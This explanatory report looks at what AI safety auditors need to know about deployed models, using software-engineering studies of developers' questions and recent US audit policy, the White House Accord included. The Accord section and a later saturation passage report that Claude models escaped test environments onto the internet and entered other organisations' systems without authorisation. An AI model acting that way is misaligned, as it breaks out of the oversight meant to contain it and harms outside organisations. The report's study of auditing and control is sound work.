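# What AI safety auditors ask about deployed models, and which of their questions remain unanswered

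## AI safety auditors and the idea of an information need

AI safety auditors examine AI systems, and the companies that build them, to find out whether the systems are safe and whether the companies' claims about them are true. Some auditors are employees of AI companies, and others are outside contractors, independent researchers or government testers. They spend much of their time trying to answer questions, and existing tools are far better for answering some of these questions than others.

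Suppose an auditor at an independent testing firm is examining a company's public chatbot. Over two weeks, she uses the company's interface for programmers to send the model 2,000 requests for help with something dangerous, such as making a poison. The model refuses 1,990 of them. Before she can report that the chatbot refuses 99.5% of such requests, she has to know whether the version she tested behaves like the one people use. The public reaches the chatbot through a phone app, which may add instructions she never saw, let the model search the web, or filter its replies. The company may also have replaced the model during the two weeks. If any of this changes the refusal rate, her figure will be wrong for the version most people use.

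Her question is an information need, meaning a question that a person must answer to go on with a task. She may be curious about how many engineers built the chatbot, but if she can finish her report without knowing, that is not an information need. Her question also indicates roughly what evidence would settle it, which a topic like "version changes" or a product like "a better dashboard" does not. She could send the same requests by both routes and compare the replies, or get a dated record of every change from the company.

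A carelessly worded question can combine two different questions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high risk, differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

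A risk rating can mean the same thing in two groups and still be wrong more often about people in one group who never reoffend. In an invented example, 60% of people rated high and 10% of people rated low reoffend in each group. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend overall, the tool must rate 80% of the first group high and 20% of the second. Among people who never reoffend, it then wrongly rates 64% high in the first group and 10% in the second. An auditor who asks only "is the tool fair?" has not yet specified whether she needs to compare what the ratings mean in each group or how often they are wrong about people who never reoffend.

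### What a deployed model includes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. A deployed model is a model in use, together with its instructions, tools, filters and users, whether a company has released it to the public or runs it only for its own staff. Two chatbots with identical weights can behave quite differently if one operator has told the model to act as a maths tutor and another has let it run code.

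Vadlamani and colleagues point out that modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model. Several models may be chained together between data collection and someone's decision, and a failure can start where the parts connect. A teacher drafting lesson plans and a programmer fixing software also use the same model very differently, so a single failure rate for all tasks may not describe either use well. If a model fails when someone uses it in a way its maker never intended, the auditor has to decide whether that use was reasonable enough for the failure to count.

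Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a finding that was accurate on the day of the test can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it and as users change their habits. They propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. The auditor with the 99.5% figure would then need to state the model version, the instructions and the filter settings next to the number, which she can do only if she knows them.

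The same paper calls the mistake of judging a whole system or company by one part of it an "abstraction error". Testing only what the public can buy is one example, because a company may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use, and a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it.

### Who the auditors are

In the broad sense, an auditor is anyone who examines an AI system for safety, including red-teamers and evaluators. Their access ranges from the public product alone to the model's internals, the company's logs and its staff.

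Company employees usually have the most access. They can inspect training data and model internals, and they run safety tests and attack their own models. But they also work for an organisation that wants to release a product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

Contractors fall between company staff and independent auditors. A company might hire a chemist or a fraud specialist for a few weeks to try to get harmful answers out of a model. These contractors may know things the staff don't, but the company sets the task and pays for it, and they may have access to little besides the model.

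Independent third parties include non-profit testing groups such as METR, commercial assurance firms and university researchers. Brundage and colleagues write that most of these groups' assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it normally does so under an individual contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and how much is published. Vadlamani and colleagues also include ordinary users, since people who report a chatbot's failures sometimes encounter behaviour that no controlled test revealed.

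Governments also have testers, and the best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then dealt with, which is decent evidence that outside testing can be worthwhile. In May 2026, the US government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), adding to CAISI's existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these agreements are voluntary. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, disputes that CAISI is independent, partly because the centre describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

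A presidential order of June 2026 may widen this kind of testing. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), it directed a group under the National Security Agency to draw up a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The opening question is harder to answer before release, because the version that people will use does not exist yet.

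### How auditing, red-teaming and evaluation differ

These three words refer to different jobs, although people in the field use them loosely and one person may do all three jobs in a week.

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Measuring the refusal rate on the 2,000 requests is an evaluation. A red-teamer plays the attacker and tries to make the system fail, for example by disguising a request or spreading it over twenty innocent-looking messages. A single success is a finding, but a hundred failed attempts prove little because the next attacker may be cleverer.

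Auditing in the narrow sense starts from a claim or a standard. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. Part of an audit is checking specific claims, which they call verification. If the chatbot's maker states that a safety filter has covered all traffic since March, a narrow-sense auditor looks for records that would confirm this and interviews the engineers who run the filter. She may also rely on an evaluator's measurements and a red-teamer's attacks. Her confidence in the result depends on how much she had to take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for stating it.

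Checking a company's claims is only the minimum for an audit, since a company could claim very little. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, says an audit should at least be able to evaluate claims about a system's fitness for purpose, its performance, and the processes and controls around it. It also says an audit should apply substantive criteria, whatever the company has claimed, and that a broad inquiry among stakeholders should produce those criteria.

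All three roles can share an information need but want different things from the answer. For example, all three need to know whether the tested version of a model matches the one in use. The evaluator wants her percentage to hold for real users, the red-teamer wants to know whether his attack would work on the live product, and the narrow-sense auditor wants to know which version the company's claim was about.

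### The White House Accord and the deadline of 31 December 2026

Outside audits of AI companies have so far mostly been arranged privately, but this is changing quickly in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, although the September reports list Elon Musk as signing for xAI. The two-page document creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump called it morally binding. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had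 disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The fullest account of the wording is in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
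- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord set no dates. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement, reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 the companies are to announce a plan for their technical controls, set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for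 the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Under the September text, the auditors' job was to check whether the controls work as intended. In the December text, it was to monitor model safety, which is broader and vaguer. A filter can work as its designers intended and still let through a harm they didn't foresee, so it could pass an audit of controls when it should fail an audit of model safety. The schedule is also odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts work in early January may therefore have no agreed minimum to test against.

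Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not specifying who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter rules on who may offer it, but her complaint seems right. Nothing in the reported wording would stop a company from hiring the firm that helped to design its controls, or from agreeing a scope that leaves out the largest risks.

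Six companies are therefore about to bring in outside auditors under a loosely defined brief, much of which the auditors will have to define themselves. It would help to know which questions they will need to answer and which of those they can answer with their current tools.

### From single questions to a list of unmet needs

Software engineering researchers have a method for this, which they developed by studying programmers at work. They watch, interview or survey practitioners, or read their records, and write down what each person needed to find out. They then merge questions that differ only in wording and group the results by theme to make a question catalogue. Next they rank the questions by asking practitioners how much an answer would matter to their work. Finally they check the questions against existing tools. A question is answerable if some tool, with the access the person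 has, yields evidence good enough for the decision at hand. An important question that fails this test is an unmet need. Whether the auditor's question about versions is answerable depends on what she has to decide. Sending the same requests through the app and the programmers' interface would expose a large difference in refusals, but it could easily miss a rare one.

A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that applies all three steps to AI safety auditors. Interviews with auditors and red-teamers, and the investigations some of them have published, provide material for a list of questions. Such a list is an inference about what auditors need, and it stays provisional until someone asks working auditors to rank the questions.

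## How researchers collect developers' questions

Programmers don't keep lists of the questions they ask at work, so researchers collect them through observation, interviews, surveys and written records. These methods produce noticeably different lists, so the choice of method matters to anyone compiling a list of auditors' questions.

### Watching developers at Microsoft

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 Microsoft developers do their normal work for about 90 minutes each. One observer sat with each developer and took notes by hand. The researchers asked the developers to treat the observer as a newcomer to the team, which gave the developers a reason to explain what they were doing. Most thought aloud without prompting. If a step's purpose was unclear, the observer could ask, "What are you looking for?"

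The observers recorded developers' goals, such as finding the method that had computed a wrong value, but not individual keystrokes. They timed each entry to the minute and typed up their notes right after the session. The team then divided the logs into kinds of work, including writing code, reproducing failures and triaging bugs (deciding which reported faults are real and worth fixing). Within each kind, they picked out the moments when a developer wanted to know something and reduced them to 21 general questions.

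For every search, Ko and colleagues recorded where the developer looked and whether the developer acquired the information, deferred the search intending to return to it, or gave up. A few searches were still under way when the session ended. The researchers counted information as acquired if the developer was satisfied with the answer. They did not check whether answers were true, so a confident but wrong answer from a colleague would count if the developer accepted it.

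### The searches that failed

*The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010) later listed the seven questions with the highest percentages of searches that developers deferred or gave up.

| Question | Searches | Deferred or given up | Longest search observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What code caused this program state? | 31 | 61% | 21 minutes |
| Why was the code implemented this way? | 18 | 44% | 21 minutes |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | 27 | 41% | 49 minutes |
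| What code could have caused this behavior? | 22 | 36% | 17 minutes |
| How have the resources I depend on changed? | 25 | 24% | 9 minutes |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 27 | 15% | 21 minutes |
| What have my coworkers been doing? | 43 | 14% | 11 minutes |

A program state is the set of values a program holds at one moment. A developer who finds gibberish in a field might want to know which code put it there. Developers mostly used a debugger that pauses the program at a chosen line, and they had to break their question into many small ones, such as what a certain variable contained at that point. Few considered more than one possible cause at a time. Ko and colleagues suggest that the ranking may be due to many of the teams being in a bug-fixing phase. A team designing a new product might have spent far less time looking for the causes of failures.

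The gap between the first two rows is also smaller than it looks. Five of the 18 searches for the reason behind a piece of code were unfinished when the session ended, and the 44% failure rate includes them in the total but not among the failures. Without the unfinished searches, developers failed in 8 of 13 cases (62%), compared with 19 of 30 (63%) for the cause of a program state.

The reasons for design decisions were hard to find because most existed only in coworkers' heads. Some were in email threads, bug reports or personal notebooks, but developers rarely searched these, because they expected them to be out of date. One developer complained that the team held long design meetings and then never wrote down the reasons for its decisions. Fifteen of the 17 developers put off a decision because they didn't know enough about the design.

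Coworkers were developers' most common source of information. They accounted for 83 of the 302 uses of a source in Venolia's table, which covers 20 of the 21 questions. Software tools came second with 42. When developers wanted to know the implications of a change, they asked a coworker 13 times out of 14. If the coworker was away, they sent an email and the task stalled. One developer had a tester nine time zones away reproduce a bug because nobody else had the right machine configuration.

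An outside auditor probably has a harder time getting answers. She may want to know why a chatbot's filter lets certain medical questions through, but the engineer who knows works for the company she is auditing and may not be free to tell her.

### Where the survey disagreed with the observations

Ko and colleagues also surveyed a different group of developers about the 21 types of information. According to *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, a later review and interview study by Krüger and Hebig, 42 developers responded. They indicated how strongly they agreed that each type was important for making progress, unavailable or hard to obtain, and of questionable accuracy.

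The developers' ratings mostly matched the observations. They rated the information that the observed group had sought most often as more important, and they rated the information that group had often put off seeking as harder to get.

In Ko and colleagues' study, 15 of the 17 observed developers wanted to know at least once what their coworkers had been doing, more developers than had any other need, but survey respondents rated this as relatively unimportant. Ko and colleagues suggest that people find this information so often and so easily that they no longer think about it. Krüger and Hebig noticed that, in the same survey, all seven questions about the code's context, such as who is responsible for it or how it has changed, ranked among the nine least important of the 21 questions, although developers asked them about as often as the rest. They say such questions may be easy to answer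 or may not matter much. How important coworker awareness appears therefore depends on whether researchers count developers' questions or ask developers to rate them.

The survey and the observations also differed on how hard it is to find out the implications of a change. The observed developers got this information in all 14 of their searches, but the survey respondents rated it as fairly hard to obtain. Both results could be right if developers usually stopped searching once they had a coworker's opinion, even though it wasn't very reliable. Ko and colleagues do list the implications of a change among the things that developers could find out only with questionable accuracy. If this explanation is right, developers can have a 100% success rate on a question they cannot answer well.

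### What other methods find and miss

Observation doesn't rely on developers' memories, but an observer can't see everything they do. Ko and colleagues could not record when a developer recalled a fact or glanced at a colleague's status in a chat program. Several visitors looked into an office, saw the observer and left, so the study probably missed some conversations. All 17 developers also worked for the same company.

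Another option is to watch people do a particular kind of task. Sillito (2006), in *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, studied programmers who were changing existing programs. One group was newcomers working on changes the researchers had assigned, and the other was industrial programmers making their own changes to code they already knew. Krüger and Hebig count 25 participants. The resulting catalogue has 44 types of question, grouped into four categories by the kind and scope of information needed to answer them. Assigned tasks make sessions easier to compare, but participants will only ask the questions the task raises. For example, a newcomer who is assigned a change doesn't need to ask whether it is worth making, which was a common question among Ko's developers.

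An hour-long interview can cover weeks of a developer's work. *Developers' Questions and the Operators and Domains for Desired Answers* (Fritz and Murphy, 2010) lists 78 questions from interviews with eleven professional developers. The companion paper, *Using information fragments to answer the questions developers ask* (2010), describes them as questions developers want to ask but lack support for. The list marks 45 of the questions as explicitly stated by a developer. The researchers presumably had more influence on the wording of the other 33.

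Well over half of the 78 questions are about who is working on what or what has changed in the code. Hardly any are about what a program does while it runs, the kind Ko's developers most often failed to answer. This is probably because Fritz and Murphy's interviews focused on questions that require combining several kinds of project information. Still, their interviewees asked for a lot of help with following coworkers, which Ko's survey respondents had rated as unimportant. People may want a tool for something even if they give it a low rating.

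A survey reaches more people. For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers (2010) asked Microsoft developers which such questions they had recently asked, and 179 replied. Many wrote whole paragraphs, with stories and scenarios, which the researchers broke up into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. No single question dominated, but the largest category was rationale, with 42 reports, including 15 from developers who had wanted to know why their predecessors hadn't written the code some other way.

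These numbers count the developers who mentioned each question, and LaToza and Myers warn that they don't measure how often the question comes up. A developer will remember a question that took a whole afternoon, but may forget one that takes two minutes every day. The survey's wording also excluded easy questions and most questions that weren't about code. But the survey did reveal difficulty that observers could overlook. Developers reported the implications of a change 21 times, more than any other question, which fits the ratings in Ko's survey better than the 14 successful searches.

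Finally, researchers can look for questions in existing records, such as bug reports. *Information Needs in Bug Reports* (Breu, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) found 947 questions in 600 bug reports, 300 chosen at random from each of two open-source projects, Eclipse (a programming environment) and Mozilla (a web browser and related programs). A passage counted as a question only if it asked for information or feedback about the bug or its fix. "Which operating system are you using?" counted, but a rhetorical question or a request to submit a piece of code did not.

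Records cover much longer periods than an observer can. Developers tended to ask for missing information soon after someone reported a bug and to discuss corrections later, so a study of only the first day would include too many requests for information and too few questions about corrections. One Mozilla question, "Is this still an issue?", got a reply only after more than four years. Nearly a third of the questions never got a reply. In the Mozilla project, half of the questions to users went unanswered, compared with 28% of those to developers. But Breu and colleagues counted even poor replies as responses, and some of the unanswered questions had become irrelevant as the discussion moved on.

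The main weakness of records is that they contain only what somebody chose to write down. Published investigations of AI systems share this weakness when used as a source of auditors' questions. Auditors describe the questions they pursued, and may leave out the ones they dropped because they couldn't answer them.

### From a remark to a catalogue

Every method produces notes, transcripts or messages that researchers have to turn into a catalogue of questions. They first label passages so that they can group similar ones, a step called coding.

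At 9:41 one morning, a developer whom Ko and colleagues call J was waiting for files to copy to a server. He decided to use the time to submit a fix for another bug, and opened a tool that displays the changes a programmer has made. At 9:43 he said, "Oh damn, I have some mixed changes." Some of his edits belonged to the bug fix and others to a design change he was still working on, so he had to separate them.

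J did not ask a question, so the coder has to infer one. The coder might first write "Which of these edits belong to the bug fix and which to the design change?" This is accurate but applies only to J that morning. Other developers had to merge their code with a colleague's and then work out which differences they were supposed to submit. Ko and colleagues covered both situations with the question "Which changes are part of this submission?" and filed it under submitting a change, next to questions about mistakes and team conventions. Two of the 17 developers had this need, and according to Venolia's table, they found the answer in three of four searches.

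If the coder had written the broader question "What has changed?", it would also have covered a separate item on Ko's list, about changes to resources that a developer depends on. J needed to sort his own edits, while a developer in the other situation needs to hear about somebody else's, so a tool that does one job may be useless for the other. A sensible rule is to merge two questions if the same kind of evidence would answer both.

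Two questions with identical wording can express different needs. "Who owns this piece of code?" appears twice on Fritz and Murphy's list because it can mean either the person who changed the code most recently or the person who has changed it most. "Is the tool fair?" was ambiguous in the same way in the COMPAS dispute. But the list also has separate entries for "Who is working on what?" and "Who is working on what at the moment?", and both would fit under Ko's single question about what coworkers have been doing. The length of a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of how many needs people have.

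LaToza (2017), in the lecture slides *Information Needs*, calls questions recursive because answering one can require answering others. To fix one design problem, a developer may have to ask why a variable exists, and then where the program uses it. Researchers have to decide which of these levels to record, and their choice greatly affects the totals. *Live Programming and Software Evolution* (2019), a partial replication of Sillito's work, reports 1,161 questions from 17 sessions, or about 68 per session. Ko's 17 sessions produced a few hundred searches in all. The tasks were different, but the gap probably also comes partly from what each study chose to record.

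Merging similar questions can change which question ranks first. In LaToza and Myers's survey, the 21 reports about the implications of a change include five about programs that use the code, three about security, three about concurrency (parts of a program running at the same time), and several smaller groups. If the researchers had kept these groups separate, the largest would have had five reports, and a question about what a piece of code does in a particular case would have ranked first with 16. Researchers could similarly split an auditor's question about the effects of a model update into effects on refusals, tool use, performance in other languages and so on.

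### Checking the coding and knowing when to stop

Because coding depends so much on judgement, researchers often have several people code the same material and measure how far they agree. Breu and colleagues wrote each question on a card and sorted the cards without fixing the groups in advance, which produced 40 groups in eight categories. Three of the researchers then independently sorted a random sample of 100 cards into the finished scheme. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.655.

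Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the cards fell into the eight categories in the same proportions as the full set, two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree on about 16% of the cards, and a kappa of 0.655 would mean that the two sorters agreed on about 71%. That is enough to be confident that questions about corrections (240) outnumber questions about process (25), but it is less convincing for close comparisons, such as clarification (114) against triaging (94).

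The agreement figure also covers only the sorting. One researcher decided which passages counted as questions and wrote all the cards, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have picked the same passages. Ko and colleagues had a single person categorise their logs, so they have no agreement figure. They believe their numbers are right to within an order of magnitude. On that basis, the difference between 61% and 14% in the table of failed searches is probably real, but the one between 41% and 36% may not be.

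Researchers usually stop collecting questions at saturation, when new sessions no longer add anything to the catalogue. Ko and colleagues observed as many developers as they had time for. Most needs turned up among several developers from different teams, which suggests that the list covers the common ones. But they would have missed one need, "What information was relevant to my task?", if they had not observed a particular developer who sometimes had about 20 windows open and lost track of what each was for.

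Rare needs can easily go unobserved in a study of 17 sessions. A need that arises in half of all sessions is almost certain to appear in at least one of the 17, but one that arises in one session in twenty has about a 42% chance of appearing in none of them (0.95 to the power of 17). Rare questions can be very important in safety work. An auditor may seldom need to ask whether a supposedly isolated test is connected to the internet, but the incidents that Anthropic reported before the White House Accord show what can happen when it is.

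Saturation also depends on how general the questions are and whom the researchers observe. Researchers stop finding new broad questions sooner than new narrow ones. A tenth session with a bug-fixing team may add no new questions, even if a first session with a designer would add many. Ko and colleagues thought that testers and the architects who plan software's overall structure might have different needs from developers, and recommended studying them separately.

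## How questions are ranked by importance

A catalogue can easily contain a hundred questions, too many to build tools for at once, so researchers ask practitioners which ones matter most. Ko and colleagues had 42 developers rate 21 types of information. In *Analyze This! 145 Questions for Data Scientists in Software Engineering*, Begel and Zimmermann (2013) surveyed more than 800 engineers at Microsoft, using one survey to collect questions and another to rate them.

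### Two surveys at Microsoft

In September 2012, Begel and Zimmermann invited 1,500 randomly chosen engineers to imagine working with a team of data scientists who study software development. Each engineer could list up to five questions for the team, and say why they wanted to know and what they would do with the answers. The researchers gave five example questions because feedback from a pilot had convinced them that people needed examples. One was whether unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code) save more time in debugging than they take to write and maintain. The researchers got 728 questions from 203 people, a response rate of 13.5%.

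The engineers were mostly proposing research topics, so many of their replies are not quite information needs. For example, a developer can fix a bug without knowing whether code reviews are generally worthwhile. But the same rating procedure would work for questions that people need answered before they can continue a task.

Begel and Zimmermann put each question on a card and together sorted the cards until they agreed on the groups. They discarded 49 cards that contained only general comments and placed the other 679 in 12 categories, such as testing practices and productivity. Because many questions overlapped or were very specific, the researchers condensed them into 145 shorter ones.

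Some of this condensing was drastic. One engineer had asked whether software gets worse with age, another how security vulnerabilities relate to the age and complexity of code, and a third what a body of code will cost to maintain. All three became "How does the age of code affect its quality, complexity, maintainability, and security?" An engineer who votes for the combined question may care only about security, in which case a study of maintenance costs would not help her.

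For the rating survey, Begel and Zimmermann invited 2,500 engineers whom they had not approached before, and 607 replied. They expected many people to give up if they had to rate all 145 questions, so they used a split questionnaire, dividing the questions into ten blocks and giving each person two at random. They collected 16,765 ratings, an average of 27.6 per person and about 115 per question.

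Random assignment prevented people keen on testing from choosing to rate only the testing questions. But the blocks mostly followed the categories, so each question appeared with others on the same theme, and people may have rated it partly by comparison with the other questions in its block.

### The scale and its three percentages

Respondents rated how important it was to have a data analytics team answer each question. They could choose Essential, Worthwhile, Unimportant, Unwise or "I don't understand".

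Begel and Zimmermann based this scale on Noriaki Kano's model of customer satisfaction. Essential corresponds to Kano's must-haves, which customers take for granted and badly miss when they are absent, Worthwhile to features that please customers, and Unwise to features that put them off. Kano asked customers how they would feel with a feature and without it, and worked out from the two answers whether it was a must-have. The Microsoft engineers rated a question as essential directly, which is quicker but makes it easier to exaggerate the question's importance.

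Let E, W, Ui and Uw be the numbers of people who rated a question Essential, Worthwhile, Unimportant and Unwise. Begel and Zimmermann computed three percentages for each question:

- Essential = E / (E + W + Ui + Uw)
- Worthwhile+ = (E + W) / (E + W + Ui + Uw)
- Unwise = Uw / (E + W + Ui + Uw)

The published figures for "How do users typically use my application?" are consistent with 120 votes, of which 96 were for Essential, 23 for Worthwhile, none for Unimportant and one for Unwise. Those counts give 80.0% for Essential, 99.2% for Worthwhile+ (Essential or Worthwhile) and 0.8% for Unwise.

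An average score would be simpler, but it would require deciding how far apart the four answers are. It would also hide disagreement, because a question that half the respondents consider essential and half consider harmful could get the same average as one nobody cares about.

The percentages exclude people who chose "I don't understand", so a specialised question can rank highly on the votes of a few people. In *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015) used the same scale to survey 512 Microsoft practitioners, who rated summaries of 571 research papers. A paper about an algorithm for statistical inference made the top ten with 50% Essential, but only 14 people had rated it and said they understood it. The other nine each had at least 25 such ratings. A question about the internals of an AI model could rank highly among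 auditors for the same reason, since most of them may never look inside one.

### What the engineers wanted and what they opposed

| Question | Essential | Worthwhile+ | Unwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do users typically use my application? | 80.0% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| What parts of a software product are most used and/or loved by customers? | 72.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| How effective are the quality gates we run at checkin? | 62.4% | 96.6% | 0.9% |
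| How can we improve collaboration and sharing between teams? | 54.5% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| How can we measure the productivity of a Microsoft employee? | 19.1% | 70.9% | 20.9% |
| Which individual measures correlate with employee productivity? | 7.3% | 44.5% | 25.5% |

Of the 24 questions that made the top 20 for either Essential or Worthwhile+, nine are about customers, including the top two. The third-place question is about quality gates, which are checks that code must pass before it joins the shared version. For 140 of the 145 questions, more than half of the engineers' ratings were Worthwhile or better, so Worthwhile+ does little to separate good questions from very good ones.

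The five questions with the most Unwise votes were all about measuring or comparing individual employees. Begel and Zimmermann attribute this to fear, since someone with a bad rating could lose their job. But 70.9% of raters thought it at least worthwhile to find out how to measure an employee's productivity. Individual contributors were keener on this than managers (77.3% against 57.1%), which surprised the researchers.

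A question's rank also depends on which percentage a researcher sorts by. The question about the trade-off between releasing more features and releasing more often ranked 18th by Essential but 64th by Worthwhile+. Fewer people valued an answer to it than to many other questions, but those who did tended to feel strongly. Sorting by Essential is useful for finding urgent needs, though it favours questions that matter a great deal to a minority.

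### How much of a ranking is luck

A different random sample of engineers would have produced slightly different percentages. If a share p of n raters choose an answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 50% and n = 115, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/115) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points either way. If all 607 respondents had rated every question, the margin would have been 4 points, so splitting the questionnaire more than doubled it.

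The margin for the difference between two questions is larger, about 13 points when both are near 50%, because both percentages can be off. The top two questions are 8 points apart and the margin for that gap is between 10 and 11 points, so the survey doesn't establish which of them engineers consider more essential. The first and third clearly differ, at nearly 18 points apart. From 4th to 20th place, the Essential share falls only from 54.5% to 41.7%, a drop roughly equal to the margin for comparing two questions. Adjacent questions in that range could easily swap places in a repeat survey.

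Publishing such results in tiers would be more honest. At Microsoft, two customer questions rank clearly highest, perhaps with quality gates slightly behind, followed by a large group whose order the survey doesn't establish. The margins of error also cover only random sampling error. Three quarters of the invited engineers did not reply, and nobody knows how they would have voted.

### How rank depends on who votes

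Begel and Zimmermann could look up respondents' jobs in the employee database. For the question "How many new bugs are introduced for every bug that is fixed?", 41.9% of testers chose Essential, compared with 27.3% of developers and 12.5% of program managers. An overall Essential share of 41.9% would have put the question in the top 20, and a share of 12.5% would have put it in the bottom 20. Program managers were 40.5% of the respondents, so they had the largest influence on the combined ranking. If testers had been a larger share of respondents, the question would have ranked higher even if each group had answered the same way.

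These comparisons rest on small groups. Judging from the published percentages, only about 31 testers and 48 program managers rated the question about new bugs. On this question alone, the gap between them is still too large to blame on sampling error, but Begel and Zimmermann tested many questions. They fitted 435 statistical models, three per question, and tested seven background characteristics, such as discipline, region and years at the company. They reported 29 differences that would each arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With that many tests, roughly 30 such differences (435 × 7 × 0.01) would be expected even if background made no difference.

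That estimate is probably too high, because for most questions hardly anyone chose Unwise, which makes false alarms less likely. Many of the differences also make sense, such as testers' interest in duplicate tests, but any one of them could be due to chance.

Some groups may also rate more generously than others. Testers gave the highest rating, or tied for it, in nine of the ten differences between disciplines. Lo and colleagues likewise found that testers rated 76% of research ideas Essential or Worthwhile, compared with 71% for all participants. In the same study, the least experienced quarter of participants gave these ratings 75% of the time and the most experienced quarter 64%. A five-point difference in generosity can't account for the gap over new bugs, but it could easily move a question several places in the ranking.

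AI auditors do different jobs, so a company's own red-teamers and an outside firm checking the company's claims could rank the same questions very differently. A combined ranking would mostly reflect the views of whichever group sent in more replies.

### The replication at ING

Huijgens, Rastogi and colleagues repeated both surveys at ING, a Dutch bank with about 15,000 IT staff, in *Questions for Data Scientists in Software Engineering* (2020). They invited 1,002 engineers to propose questions, and 116 sent in 336. Another 271 people filled in their job details but stopped when asked for a written answer. The researchers discarded 49 questions and condensed the rest into 171. To keep the comparison fair, the person who did most of the sorting avoided reading the Microsoft paper until the work was finished. The researchers then invited 1,296 other engineers to rate the questions, and 128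 did.

The broad themes were similar at ING and Microsoft. Huijgens and colleagues matched every ING category to one or more of Microsoft's, and engineers at both companies asked about code quality, testing and productivity.

Part of this agreement may come from the survey form. Four of the five examples that Begel and Zimmermann gave their respondents reappear almost word for word on ING's list. Huijgens and colleagues reused Microsoft's survey questions where they could, so they probably showed their engineers the same examples.

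ING's engineers showed far less interest in customers, and only two of their 336 questions contained the word "customer". The top-rated question, which 68.4% rated Essential, was about what affects the performance of development teams with regard to happiness and pleasure in their work. The engineers no longer asked whether to adopt agile methods (developing software in short cycles), but they did ask about automated release systems, which were a new topic. Huijgens and colleagues suggest that agile methods had become normal by 2019. But the company and the year both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

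Raters were less opposed to measuring individuals and more divided about it. For example, 22.2% called the question of what makes a great coder Unwise, while 44.4% called it Essential.

ING's exact ranks are not very reliable. Huijgens and colleagues report 21,888 ratings, or about 123 per question, and conclude that the ranks are stable. That total seems to be a mistake, because it is exactly 128 × 171, the number of ratings if every participant had rated every question. Participants received only 22.1 questions each on average, which makes about 2,800 ratings, or 16 to 17 per question. The published percentages fit the lower number. For example, the top question's 68.4% Essential and 94.7% Worthwhile+ match 13 and 18 people out of 19.

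With so few raters, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points for shares near 50%. Even the top question is not clearly ahead of those tied for 44th place, which 40.0% of raters called Essential.

ING's list accidentally includes a check on its own reliability, because the question "Do distributed version control systems offer any advantages over centralized version control systems?" appears twice, under different categories. One copy ranked 30th by Worthwhile+, with 90.0%, and the other ranked last, with 18.2%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, even with only about ten raters for each copy. The surrounding questions may have influenced the raters, or the data may contain an error.

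The breakdown by job has problems too. Huijgens and colleagues report that 72.7% of developers rated a question about the cost of data as Essential, but only 5.6% of all raters did. Developers made up too large a share of the raters for both figures to be right. These problems with the ratings don't affect the findings about themes, which are based on the questions people wrote.

### Whether votes measure importance

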